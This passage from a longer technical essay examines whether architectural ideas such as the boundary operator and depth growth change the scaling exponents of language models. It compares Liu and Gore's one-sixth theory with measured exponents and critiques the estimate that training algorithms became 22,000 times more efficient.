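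The fitted exponent rises about 5%, from 0.111 to 0.117. This is roughly the rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured for six years of refinements to the transformer, and about half the rise that Tian's formula implies for mixture-of-experts models.

### The boundary operator

Residual connections add the output of each transformer layer, also called a block, to the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each token. Chen and colleagues divide the stack of blocks into three roughly equal parts. The prelude turns the text into an early representation, e. The core processes e in one or more passes, and the coda turns the result into a prediction.

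In a standard transformer, the residual stream grows from block to block. Suppose, as a simplification, that every block adds an update of size 1 in an unrelated direction. After 25 blocks the stream has size 5, so the next update is a fifth as large as the stream it changes. Late blocks in a deep network may therefore do very little, a problem known as the curse of depth.

The boundary operator counteracts this:

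BO(h, e) = Norm(h) + αe

Here h is the current residual stream. Norm rescales it to a standard size so that the next updates have their full effect again. Adding back e, with a tuned weight α close to 1, gives later blocks direct access to the early representation. The network applies the operator before each core pass and before the coda. The operator adds no trained parameters and almost no arithmetic.

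The operator's two halves work much better together than alone. In small models with 11 blocks, the loss was 3.277 with neither half, 3.278 with normalizing alone, 3.269 with adding back e alone, and 3.256 with both.

### How the model grows

The core can run several times. If every pass uses the same weights, the network is a looped transformer, which gains depth without more parameters. If each pass has its own weights, the network is a deeper transformer with the operator between its parts.

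The growing model with separate weights works as follows at one of the smaller sizes:

1. Training starts with two prelude blocks, two cores of three blocks each, and three coda blocks. The model has 11 blocks and about 240 million parameters.
2. Between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, the program copies both trained cores and inserts the copies after the originals. The model now has 17 blocks and about 320 million parameters.
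3. Training continues on the whole network, and the copies gradually become different from the originals.

If the model grows after processing 70% of its training text, it uses an average of 12.8 blocks per token, about a quarter less than if it ran all 17 from the start.

### Eight scaling ladders

Chen and colleagues trained eight designs on web text, each with its own recipe and at seven or eight model sizes, from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. They first tuned each design's settings at a small size, in two rounds of sweeps of up to 144 runs in total. Then they estimated the best number of training tokens per parameter, the best time to grow the model, and how much to lower the learning rate for larger models. The standard transformer did best with about 5 tokens per parameter, the operator with 6, and the growing models with 7 or 8.

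The table shows compute-equivalent gains over the standard transformer. Three of the shared-weight figures are the separate-weight gains divided by the reported ratios between the two.

| Design | Gain at 10^18 FLOPs | Gain at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra depth, no operator | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, one core used twice | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator, two separate cores | 1.19 | 1.34 |
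| Operator, one core, growing from two passes to four | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator, two separate cores, growing to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone gives a constant gain, and using a shared core twice adds no gain beyond the operator's. The growing model with separate cores has the largest total gain, but the operator contributes more to the change in slope than growth does. Over the two orders of magnitude, the operator's gain rises by 12%, while the additional gain from growth rises by 6%, from 1.09-fold to 1.16-fold.

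Sharing weights slightly hurts performance when fresh text is plentiful but helps when it is scarce. Chen and colleagues also trained models on the same 100 million tokens repeated ten times, and the best number of passes through a shared core rose from about one to about seven as compute grew. Adding passes took 2.2 times less compute to match the best result from enlarging the model, probably because extra passes add no parameters that could memorise the text.

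### A 7.4-billion-parameter test

To test the fitted curve, Chen and colleagues trained a model that grew from 5.0 to 7.4 billion parameters. Training used 1.23×10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest compute in the fit. They trained it on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, after repeating the ladders for the standard and the growing model on the same data. The final loss was 0.03 lower than forecast.

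The growing model's curve therefore held for nearly another order of magnitude. The reported 1.8-fold gain at that scale is less certain because it compares two fitted curves, and the largest standard transformer had used only about a tenth as much compute. If about 0.75 of the loss was still reducible, as the smaller runs suggest, the forecast error of 0.03 is equivalent to about 40% in compute. A standard transformer might have beaten its own forecast by more or by less, so the actual gain could be smaller or larger. Training one with the same compute would resolve the uncertainty.

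The projected gain at 10^25 FLOPs is 2.7-fold, assuming that the exponents fitted on FineWeb-Edu, 0.1095 and 0.1146, stay the same for five more orders of magnitude of compute. Even then, the gain doubles only about once every seven orders of magnitude and would not reach tenfold before about 10^37 FLOPs.

The paper also reports a much larger gap in compute, from a comparison with GPT-3. On CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, the 7.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.3865. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 19 times as much compute, has an estimated score of 0.3852. Chen and colleagues call this gap "indicative rather than a controlled comparison", because the training text differed and the GPT-3 score came from a separate evaluation.

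The paper's curves show that the new design accounts for only a small part of the gap. To match the scores of various GPT-3 models, a standard transformer trained with the paper's methods would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing one. The remaining difference, at least fivefold, must therefore come from better text, better optimizers and other changes since 2020. Training has become cheaper for many reasons. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reports that the cost of reaching GPT-2's CORE score fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years.

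### How tuning changes the measured slope

The operator no longer steepened the scaling curve when Chen and colleagues trained the model with settings they had tuned for the standard transformer. The model was still better than the transformer at each size, but its advantage no longer grew with compute. At the small size used for tuning, the transformer's settings raised the model's loss by only 0.008, equivalent to losing about 4% of the compute. That penalty had to grow by only about another tenth of the compute across the range of model sizes to cancel the change in slope.

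Other mistakes make a new design look better than it is. The standard transformer's best learning rate falls 5.6-fold between 210 million and 1.8 billion parameters, while the operator model's falls 3.6-fold. When the team kept the small-scale settings at every size, the standard transformer's results worsened most, so the gains of the looped and growing models looked larger than they were.

Optimizers have the same problem. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate could drift as networks became wider, even with scaling rules derived from theory, unless they also controlled the size of each update more directly. The new experiments also cast some doubt on their finding that Muon has a constant advantage. Chen and colleagues found that the gain over Adam stayed constant when only width increased, but shrank when depth increased too.

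The operator's dependence on tuning weakens earlier evidence that architecture doesn't affect the scaling exponent, because a study that used one recipe for every design could have missed a real change. Finding out whether any did would require repeating the old comparisons with each design tuned separately.

The same doubt applies to the new result. In the tuning sweeps, a learning rate wrong by a factor of two wasted roughly a tenth of the compute. If the largest standard transformers had such an error and the smallest did not, the error would produce nearly all of the operator's slope gain. The team fitted its learning-rate rule on models of up to about 330 million parameters and extended it to 1.8 billion. However, the exponent in that rule would have to be wrong by about 0.3, several times its standard error, so a mistuned learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

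### Usable depth

Chen and colleagues explain both slope gains in terms of computational depth, their term for the number of blocks that meaningfully affect the prediction. A standard transformer can waste compute on blocks that barely change the residual stream, and also early in training, when it is learning simple patterns and cannot yet use all its blocks. The operator would reduce the first kind of waste, and growing the model during training would reduce the second. If deeper networks waste a larger share of their compute, that share grows with the compute budget, because larger compute-optimal models are also deeper.

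The researchers estimated usable depth by converting the residual stream after each block into a prediction and finding where that prediction came close to the final one. At 10^20 FLOPs, this happened at block 20 in the deeper transformer without the operator, at block 24 with the operator, and at block 36 in the growing model.

The best support for the explanation comes from an experiment that held depth fixed and increased only width. The operator still helped, but by a constant factor. Other results fit the explanation less well. The single-pass operator model had a steeper curve than the standard transformer but almost the same measured usable depth. Growing to six or eight passes instead of four increased usable depth without consistently lowering the loss. When the operator model had twice the depth for its width, its advantage over the standard transformer no longer grew with compute,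 although deeper networks should have more waste to remove.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence about growth in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*. They trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, adding layers in the middle during training. On one reasoning task, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model was already close to its final accuracy at layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Their best growth method also raised the larger model's score on mathematical word problems from 13.8 to 18.6. However, this method only matched the ordinary model's loss, while training about 29% faster, and results at two sizes give little evidence about the slope of the scaling curve.

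Kapl and colleagues also tested a different normalization method, designed to make late layers more useful. In their models it made them less useful, and its small benefit at 360 million parameters had disappeared at 1.7 billion. Normalizing the residual stream therefore does not always make late layers more useful.

If the explanation is right, the growing gain may have a limit. In the simplest case, a 1.55-fold gain means that the standard transformer wastes 35% of its compute, and a 2.7-fold gain means that it wastes 63%. The wasted share could rise that far, but it doesn't follow from the explanation that it must. If the share levels off, the gain will too, and the two curves will become parallel again.

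### Independent evidence

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a reply to them. The closest independent result is *SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other institutions. Their design runs the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's layers twice with the same weights. To offset the second pass, they made the layers narrower and added experts, which kept compute per token, total parameters and the memory for earlier tokens within about 4% of the ordinary model's.

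The looped model's exponent was 5.5% higher, at 0.250 instead of 0.237. Depending on the share of active experts, the model saved 7–10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 15–18% at 10^21. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore rose by 9 or 10% for a tenfold increase in compute, surprisingly close to the 9% rise for the growing model with separate cores.

They agree less about the cause. *SMELT* found a steeper curve from looping with shared weights, but such looping added nothing to the slope in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. *SMELT* also tested neither growth nor the boundary operator. It gave each design its own loss floor, and the looped model's floor was slightly higher, which by itself increases a fitted exponent. The uncertainty is also large, with a 95% interval for the sparsest models that runs from no saving to 51% at 10^22 FLOPs, just beyond the data.

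Chen and colleagues estimate a standard error below 0.001 for each slope, and the slopes of the growing model and the standard transformer differ by 0.0055. That error covers only the scatter of a few runs around each line, not mistakes in tuning. The gains within the ladders do not depend on the loss floor, but the exponents and the 2.7-fold projection do. It is reasonable to believe that the gain grows between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, and probably to 10^21. It is much less clear whether the gain would grow at a frontier company, partly because companies often train on far more than 8 tokens per parameter. The paper cites earlier evidence that further training after growth helps less when the base model has trained for longer.

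### Is the boundary operator a fundamental insight?

The operator meets the exponent criterion, although its gains imply an exponent only about 2% higher than the standard transformer's. But few people would call the operator or growth a new idea about how intelligence works, since both build on existing techniques. Earlier looped transformers normalized the residual stream between passes, and public training projects such as Karpathy's nanochat added early representations back in. Chen and colleagues applied the combination before the coda as well and tuned it separately. Researchers were already using trained networks to start larger ones by 2015.

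A residual connection takes only one line of code, but residual connections may explain much of the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers. In the blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Beren Millidge argues that smooth scaling appears only after researchers have removed a series of bottlenecks. The training objective, data, optimizer and computing infrastructure all have to work at scale, and the network has to pass signals through its whole depth without distorting them. Millidge describes the post as partly "vibes", so it offers an interpretation rather than a test of the claim.

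This interpretation fits the operator well. If an obstacle gets worse as models get larger, removing it helps larger models more, whether the obstacle is wasted depth or a badly scaled learning rate. A steeper curve then shows that the old method had such an obstacle, but it doesn't show how deep an idea was needed to remove it.

The idea of usable depth is more likely than the operator to be an insight, because it leads to predictions about other designs. Chen and colleagues suggest also growing the width, the context length and the number of experts during training, all of which developers currently fix in advance. If those changes also raised the exponent, the case for a general principle would be much stronger.

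## Theories of what sets the scaling exponent

The exponent criterion assumes that a new idea can raise the scaling exponent. If the exponent were a fixed property of text, or of any network trained to predict text, no idea would count as an insight under this criterion. Some theories attribute the exponent to the relative frequencies of common and rare patterns in the training data. Newer theories, mostly from Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and their co-workers, attribute it to general features of neural networks and hold that it hardly depends on the data. Neither approach rules out a higher exponent. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of one-sixth, which fits one well-known set of training runs but is far above the exponents that two other groups measured.

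### Exponents that come from the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2022) connected the exponent for model size to the dimension of the data, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to describe how examples differ. In a simple version of the argument, a network consists of N flat pieces that approximate a smooth function of d variables. The distance between neighbouring pieces shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows with the square of that distance, so a squared-error loss grows with the fourth power of the distance and falls as N^(−4/d). The exponent is 0.33 for 12 dimensions and 0.10 for 40.

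Michaud and colleagues (2023) instead derive the exponent from the skills a model learns, such as closing a bracket or recalling the capital of France. They assume that the i-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+u)), and that a model learns skills in order of frequency. Once it has learned the first n, it makes errors only on the rest. The reducible loss is then proportional to the sum of the remaining skills' frequencies, which scales as n^(−u).

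If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the loss falls as N^(−u). More skills also require more text. If a model has to meet a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, n grows only as D^(1/(1+u)), because the next skill is always rarer than the last, and the loss falls as D^(−u/(1+u)). Putting both exponents into the formula for compute-optimal training, αβ/(α+β), gives

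γ = u/(u + 2)

With u at 0.2, learning ten times as many skills removes 37% of the reducible loss. Learning them takes ten times the parameters and 16 times the text, so about 160 times the compute, which makes γ 0.091. This is close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, but the match is not evidence for the derivation, because the 0.2 was assumed. For any u, the derivation predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size. The original Chinchilla exponents fit this prediction (0.285 for data and 0.339 for model size), but the refitted ones do not (0.366 and 0.348).

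A data-based theory is more convincing if it starts from measurements of language. Liu and Gore cite a 2026 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues that uses the statistics of natural language to predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Chinchilla's rule of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion implies that the exponent for model size is about the same. The compute exponent would then be half the data exponent, between 0.07 and 0.095.

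Even in this family of theories, some exponents do not depend on the data. Bahri and colleagues (2024) distinguish two regimes. In the first, the amount of text is fixed and the network becomes very wide, and the remaining random error shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whatever the text is about. In the second, text is plentiful and the size of the network is the bottleneck, and the exponent depends on the structure of the data.

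The exponent can also vary when the data is fixed. Wang analysed a simplified learner whose exponent depends on the order in which it learns the pieces of a task. This learner can skip an important piece and learn less important ones first. In one example, the importance of the i-th piece is proportional to i^(−1.6). By the time the learner has acquired N pieces, it has a complete set of only about the first N^0.25. Its loss falls with an exponent between 0.15 and 0.40, depending on which later pieces it has learned. A learner that acquired the pieces in order of importance would reach 0.60 on the same data.

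### One-third in training time

Liu and Gore's theory combines three earlier results, about training time, the width of the network and its depth.

A language model applies softmax to the scores from its last layer to get the probability of each token. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must score it far above the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced the slow fall of the loss to this requirement.

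Let s be the spread of the scores. It starts small and has to grow during training. Once s is large, but still well below its ideal value, the remaining loss is about c/s for some constant c. One way to see why is that the model is now unsure only when the top two tokens have nearly the same score, and such near-ties become rarer in proportion to 1/s. The loss then has a slope of −c/s². Gradient descent increases s at a speed proportional to the steepness of that slope, so

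ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², which gives s³ ∝ τ and a loss ∝ 1/s ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, counted in steps weighted by the learning rate. Eight times as much training halves this part of the loss. The content of the text affects c but not the exponent, as long as the next token is often fairly predictable.

Liu and colleagues first tested the idea on a one-layer network with 128 possible outputs. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the correct probabilities were spread evenly and followed a power law when they were sharply peaked. They then examined Pythia, a family of public language models with saved copies from many stages of training. After they subtracted a fitted constant for each model, the loss curves for different sizes nearly coincided, with exponents close to one-third. Olmo, another public family, gave similar results.

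In the Pythia models, the spread of the scores stopped growing partway through training, yet the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall to weights that change direction instead of size, a case their equations do not cover. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax inside attention.

Pretraining normally goes through the text once, so training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text. The exponent for data should then also be one-third.

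### Inverse width

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) considers models whose width m, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, is at most a few thousand. A model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, as directions in m-dimensional space. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap and interfere with each other, an arrangement known as superposition. When many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so the loss from interference falls as 1/m.

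Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of up to 10,240 features, using weight decay to control superposition. With positive weight decay, the networks kept the most common features and dropped the rest, so the loss depended on how fast the feature frequencies declined, as in the skills argument. With negative weight decay, which kept weights from shrinking toward zero, the networks represented all the features with some overlap, and the exponent was close to 1 for many frequency distributions. The data determined the exponent again only when frequencies fell faster than about i^(−1.5), where i is a feature's frequency rank. Token frequencies in text fall roughly as 1/i, well within the range where the exponent is close to 1.

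In four families of public language models, the fitted width exponent was 0.91, with an error of 0.04, and overlaps in the output layer shrank roughly as 1/m. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that these measurements support an interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what limits the rest of the network.

### Inverse depth and one-sixth in compute

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model uses its ℓ layers. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the representations of 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts, and successive changes were only weakly related in direction. If every layer added a new level of abstraction, easy tokens should have stopped changing early while hard ones kept changing. The paper concludes that most layers act like repeated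 noisy estimates of the same thing. Averaging ℓ independent estimates reduces the typical error as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ.

Liu and colleagues fit about 200 Chinchilla runs and found a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. They also trained networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. When the large network's layers were all identical, its computation was smooth, and the exponent approached 3 after enough training. When its layers were independent, the exponent stayed near 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same law. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that their account does not explain why the layers are similar.

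Liu and Gore put the three results into one formula:

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

A large transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. The ratio m/ℓ that minimizes loss is the same for every parameter count N, so width and depth should both grow as N^(1/3), and the loss terms for width and depth then both fall as N^(−1/3). The data term falls as D^(−1/3), where D is the amount of training text. Training compute C is about 6ND, and because the two exponents are equal, the best model size and the best amount of text both grow as C^(1/2). The reducible loss therefore falls as C^(−1/6). At the best split of compute, half of this loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

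### The universality class and its coefficients

In physics, materials with different microscopic details belong to the same universality class if they follow laws with the same exponents. Liu and Gore propose that current language models form such a class. If so, a new architecture or dataset would change c_D, c_m and c_ℓ but not the exponents. They expect this to hold for mixture-of-experts models and looped transformers too, if the three mechanisms stay the same. They give Muon as an example of a constant-factor gain.

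Liu and Gore therefore think researchers should now study the coefficients. By their formulas, the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to c_D³·c_m²·c_ℓ. Halving c_ℓ would halve the compute, halving c_m would cut it to a quarter, and halving c_D would cut it to an eighth. The coefficients also determine the best shape of a network. For the Chinchilla models, they estimate that the width should be about 64 times the number of layers, although any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. All such gains would count as engineering under the exponent criterion.

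Chen and colleagues measured steeper curves for growing models, which challenges the view that exponents are fixed, but the evidence for that view is too coarse to settle the matter. Liu and Gore's free fits to four Pythia models gave time exponents from 0.31 to 0.37, and the depth exponent is even less certain. Growing a model raised γ by only about 5%, and these fits would look much the same whether exponents were fixed or a good design could raise them by 5 or 10%. The most precise fit, to the Chinchilla runs, gave a data exponent of 0.30 with an error of 0.01, about three standard errors below the one-third that the theory predicts.

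### One-sixth against the measured exponents

One-sixth is 0.167. The table compares it with compute exponents that researchers have measured for transformers.

| Source | Compute exponent | Loss floor E | Treatment of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1.9 | Estimated from a separate fit, then fixed |
| Porian and colleagues | About 0.10 | 1.68 to 2.01 | Fitted together with the exponent |
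| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 1.69 | Fitted with terms for model size and data |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (same runs) | 0.178 | 1.82 | Fitted with terms for model size and data |

All four fits subtract a similar floor from the loss, so their exponents are comparable in this respect. Only the Chinchilla runs support an exponent of one-sixth (0.167), which lies between the two exponents fitted to them. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.167, but 1,700 times as much with 0.093.

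A wrong estimate of the loss floor cannot explain the difference. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the loss falls from 4.70 at 10^16 FLOPs to 4.16 at 10^17. An exponent of one-sixth would fit both values only if the floor were about 3.0, but Porian's largest model, which used the same tokenizer and similar web text, reached a loss of 2.94.

Liu and Gore's formula applies to large, well-trained models. They suggest that the data determine the exponent earlier, when predictions are still vague. That could explain the result for Gundlach's tiny networks, since 0.093 falls within the range implied by the statistics of language. But the formula doesn't predict a flatter curve for small networks. Because most of their parameters are in the vocabulary table, which grows only in proportion to the width, the width and depth terms would fall as 1/N, and γ would be 0.25.

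Size is an even weaker explanation for Porian's result, because the models overlapped in size with Chinchilla's and the fitted curve correctly predicted the largest model's result without any steepening. The learning rate schedule may matter more. The exponent of about 0.10 comes from runs with a constant learning rate, while Hoffmann's team lowered the rate during each run. When Porian's team tried lowering it, the curve seemed to steepen. The training text and tokenizer also differed, and no experiment has separated the effects of these three differences.

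Liu and Gore found that an exponent of one-sixth also fits Farseer, a separately trained family of models. But they fixed the exponents in advance and fitted the coefficients and the floor to the data, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

### Results in which the exponent moves

Real networks learn new features during training, unlike the regression model of Ramani and Jain. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) studied how this affects the scaling exponents. According to Wang, feature learning improved the exponents for training time and compute on hard tasks, which the initial features represented poorly, but made little difference on tasks that already matched those features.

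Of the ways to raise an exponent, feature learning is the closest to a new idea about how intelligence works, in Christiano's sense, because it concerns how a system builds its own concepts. But language models already learn features, so today's scaling curves include the benefit. The result also means that the same method can meet the exponent criterion on one task and fail it on another.

Data pruning selects which examples a model trains on. According to Gundlach and colleagues, *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) found that error can fall exponentially with the amount of data if the measure for choosing examples is good enough. For example, suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 from examples labelled "above" or "below". After D random examples, the remaining uncertainty is about 1/D. If each new example instead lies in the middle of the remaining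 interval, it halves the uncertainty, which is 2^(−D) after D examples.

An exponential eventually beats any power law, so judging paradigms by their scaling exponent would put good data pruning above the transformer. Pruning selects which examples to learn from and need not change the network. It requires a way to recognise informative examples before learning from them. For ordinary text, the gains so far look much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency.

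Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that building symmetry into a network changed the scaling exponents in the atomic-force experiments that Wang lists. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms without changing their strength. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network has it built in.

The argument about dimensions suggests why. The relative positions of five atoms take 12 numbers, three of which only describe how the molecule is turned. If the network can ignore those three, it has to learn a function of nine variables, and the exponent 4/d rises from 0.33 to 0.44. The improvement comes from a fact of physics that people supplied. Ordinary text has no comparably exact symmetry, so a steeper curve for atomic forces is weak evidence of a better general way to learn.

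### Leaving the class as a definition of a new paradigm

If Liu and Gore are right, a new paradigm could be defined as a method that leaves the current universality class. Unlike the exponent criterion, this definition would not need an arbitrary threshold, because exponents would jump between distinct values, such as 1 and 3 for depth. Researchers could also look for a changed mechanism inside the network, for example in how successive layers alter a token's representation, so a curve that looked steeper only because of a badly tuned baseline would not qualify.

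Liu and his co-authors suggest several ways to raise the exponent. A model could predict tokens through a hierarchy of categories, so it never has to produce a sharply peaked distribution over the whole vocabulary. An optimizer could be better at changing the direction of weights. Or an architecture could encourage layers to build on each other instead of averaging out errors. The table uses Liu and Gore's formula to show how much some idealised changes would raise the compute exponent.

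| Change | Compute exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 64-fold |
| Depth term falls as 1/ℓ³ | 0.188 | 40-fold |
| Depth term becomes negligible | 0.200 | 32-fold |
| Training term becomes negligible | 0.333 | 8-fold |

Leaving the class might bring only a small advance. Moving from 1/ℓ to 1/ℓ³ would raise γ by about 12%, only slightly more than Tian's formula implies for mixture-of-experts models. Even a complete solution to the depth problem would raise γ by 20%, about half the difference between the LSTM and the transformer in Gundlach's experiment. A way around the slow final stage of training would raise it far more.

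The boundary may also be easy to cross. In the compression experiments, changing the weight decay was enough to move a network from data-dependent exponents to a fixed one, and few people would call a change in weight decay a new paradigm.

The transformer is also an awkward case. Deep recurrent networks such as the xLSTM share its softmax output and many residual layers, so they plausibly belong to the same class as the transformer, which would fit their nearly equal slopes. The single-layer LSTM differs mainly in having a fixed depth. If Liu and Gore's formula applies to it at all, the depth term stays constant as the model grows, and this would make its curve look flatter, rather than the lack of attention.

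For now, the definition is hard to apply because researchers don't know precisely which exponents describe the current class. Measured values for ordinary transformers range from 0.093 to 0.178. That range is wider than the difference between the exponent predicted for today's networks and the exponent for a network with no depth problem.

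## The estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient

The exponents discussed so far mostly come from controlled training runs. Other researchers have estimated the speed of algorithmic progress from existing models, and their best-known result is that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. If hundreds of small inventions produced that gain, changes in the scaling exponent played a minor part in the history of AI. But if most of it came from one or two changes that steepened the scaling curve, with the benefit growing as developers scaled up training, those changes mattered more than all the other algorithmic improvements combined.

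The 22,000-fold estimate is based on the assumption that every improvement was a constant-factor gain, so it cannot show whether any of them changed the scaling exponent. Later experiments suggest that a few changes whose benefit depends on scale account for most of the estimated gain, but that conclusion depends on extrapolating from very small models.

### Inferring progress from published models

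Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected over 400 models that researchers had tested on standard samples of Wikipedia articles or news text. For 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, they could find the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They then fitted Chinchilla's formula with an allowance for time:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−a(Y−Y0)) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−b(Y−Y0))

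N and D are again model size and training text, Y is the publication date, and Y0 is a reference year. The constants a and b set how fast the two loss terms shrink each year if N and D stay the same. The main version has no loss floor, because the data were too noisy to determine one.

Dividing a and b by the exponents α and β converts a fall in loss into a saving of resources. A year of progress reduces loss as much as multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α) and the text by e^(b/β) would. Effective compute is therefore multiplied each year by the product of these two factors.

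With the central estimates, a/α is 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06, and b/β is 0.036/0.040, or 0.90. Effective compute then grows 2.6-fold a year, so the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.7 months. The median over repeated fits was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Only the combined rate was stable across fits. Fits with a higher a had a lower b, so Ho and colleagues could not determine a and b separately, although the central estimates, taken literally, imply that nearly all progress came from better text or better use of it.

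The figure of 22,000 comes from extending this trend from 2014 to 2023, and it is very sensitive to the exact halving time and the number of years counted. A halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold in nine years and 20,000-fold in ten. Over nine years, the two ends of the 95% interval for the halving time give 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues point out that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

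They also compared the compute of models that reached similar performance in different years, which is a more direct check. The compute needed halved every 15 months for Megatron-LM's level of performance, every 6 months for GPT-2's and every 7 months for Gopher's. These results support rapid progress, but the rate depends heavily on the level chosen. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so even on the 22,000-fold estimate, scale contributed more than algorithms.

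### The test for changing exponents

In the main version, α and β are the same for every model, from the recurrent networks of 2012 to the transformers of 2023. Ho and colleagues knew this might be wrong, so they compared it with versions in which the exponents could differ. They left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss. The table gives the lowest average error for each version.

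| Version | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency gains, fixed exponents (main version) | 0.0486 |
| Yearly efficiency gains, exponents that drift over time | 0.0486 |
| Yearly efficiency gains, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 |
| Drifting exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No progress at all | 0.0631 |

A formula in which only the scaling exponents changed over time predicted no better than one with no progress at all, and adding changing exponents to the main formula did not improve its predictions. The fitted rates of change were also small, around 0.001 to 0.01. Ho and colleagues concluded that progress through changing exponents was negligible.

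The small drift rates are poor evidence for or against a change in the exponents, because their effect depends on how the program counted years. In the formula, an exponent changes by the drift rate times the logarithm of the year. If the program used the calendar year, as the formula is written, that logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. A rate of 0.01 would then change an exponent by 0.00005, and the test could hardly have detected anything. If the program instead counted years from the start of the data, the same rate would add about 0.02 to an exponent of 0.04, an increase of about half.

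A smooth drift in the exponent also poorly describes the most likely change. If the transformer steepened the curve, transformers' exponents should have jumped while LSTMs' stayed the same. The version with separate exponents allows for this, and its error was only 3% higher than the main version's. Published models differ in so many ways at once that these data can barely distinguish a change in slope from a constant-factor gain.

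This assumption greatly affects the estimated gain from the transformer. Ho and colleagues modeled the transformer as lowering the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, which they estimated at 4.6%. That is equivalent to a 6.6-fold saving in compute at 10^22 FLOPs and a 7.2-fold saving at 10^25. The saving hardly grows because their formula doesn't allow the slope to change. Gundlach and colleagues fitted separate slopes for the two networks and found a saving that was already 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. They attribute a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, but that number appears to come from Hernandez and Brown's comparison of translation systems, which the study quotes.

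### Whitfill's objection and a newer estimate

The formula also treats all laboratories as having the same algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that a laboratory chooses how much text and compute to use after seeing how well its algorithms work.

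If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the text, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. If good algorithms instead let laboratories get good results with less text, the errors are reversed. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the amount of text and algorithmic quality lowered the estimate to 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

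Some evidence supports the second case. The fitted β was 0.04, but controlled experiments on the Chinchilla models give about 0.37. Since the yearly rate is b/β, Whitfill's first guess is that the study overstated progress about ninefold. With b unchanged, the time to halve the text needed would rise from about nine months to seven years.

That correction is probably too large. The experiments used a formula with a loss floor, while the main version of the 2024 study left the floor out, which lowers the fitted exponent. Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added a floor, but they had little data to estimate it. They suggest that the difference comes from the range of model sizes in their data. Whitfill also acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

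Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, later accepted in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection was potentially "devastating". Ho still thinks algorithms probably become several times more efficient each year, partly because of comparisons between individual models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

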